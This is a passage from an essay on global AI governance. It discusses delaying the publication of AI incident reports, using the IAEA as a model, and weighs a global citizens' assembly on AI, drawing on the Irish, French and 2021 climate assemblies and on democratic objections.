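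Some reports would also be dangerous to publish. A full account of how an agent broke into a power company could help someone repeat the attack. Software companies repair a flaw before they publish its details, and a registry could also wait for repairs before publishing. The IAEA uses a less open model, in which governments report lost and stolen nuclear material to a database that they can consult, while the public receives summaries. If governments copied that model for AI, citizens would know how many incidents had occurred but not which official to blame.

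### A citizens' assembly for the world

Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who has long argued for giving power to citizens chosen by lottery, proposed a global citizens' assembly in the magazine *Noema* in September 2026. In a typical citizens' assembly, organisers draw a group that resembles the population, experts with different views brief its members, and the members debate for several weekends before making recommendations. Members don't have to win elections or, if the lottery is fair, please a government.

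National citizens' assemblies have influenced law. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, 150 citizens spent months on climate policy after President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he then rejected or weakened many of them. In 2021 organisers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss climate change, and presented their declaration, which did not bind governments, at that year's UN summit in Glasgow.

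An AI assembly would be even easier for governments to ignore than the French one, because no worldwide electorate could punish them for it. Its members could not see classified reports, and the people who chose the experts would strongly influence what members heard. A member from an authoritarian country might be punished for criticising her government. Organisers could hide members' names, but then the public would know less about who was speaking for it.

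The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a democratic objection, arguing that asking everyone else to accept the conclusions of a randomly chosen few requires a kind of blind deference. People who were not picked never authorised the members and cannot remove them. Keohane and Grant's doubt about whether a global public exists also applies here, although an assembly might help create one by giving people in different countries the same argument to follow.

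The assembly would be more useful for setting standards than for investigating. Ordinary people can decide, without seeing secret files, whether any government should use a joint body's models to track its citizens. A treaty could require the Director-General to appear before the assembly and member governments to reply in writing to its recommendations. It could also let the assembly request an inspection on the same terms as a member state. The United States or China could still refuse the inspection under the draft treaty, but under the chemical weapons rule they would need most of the other governments to help them stop it.
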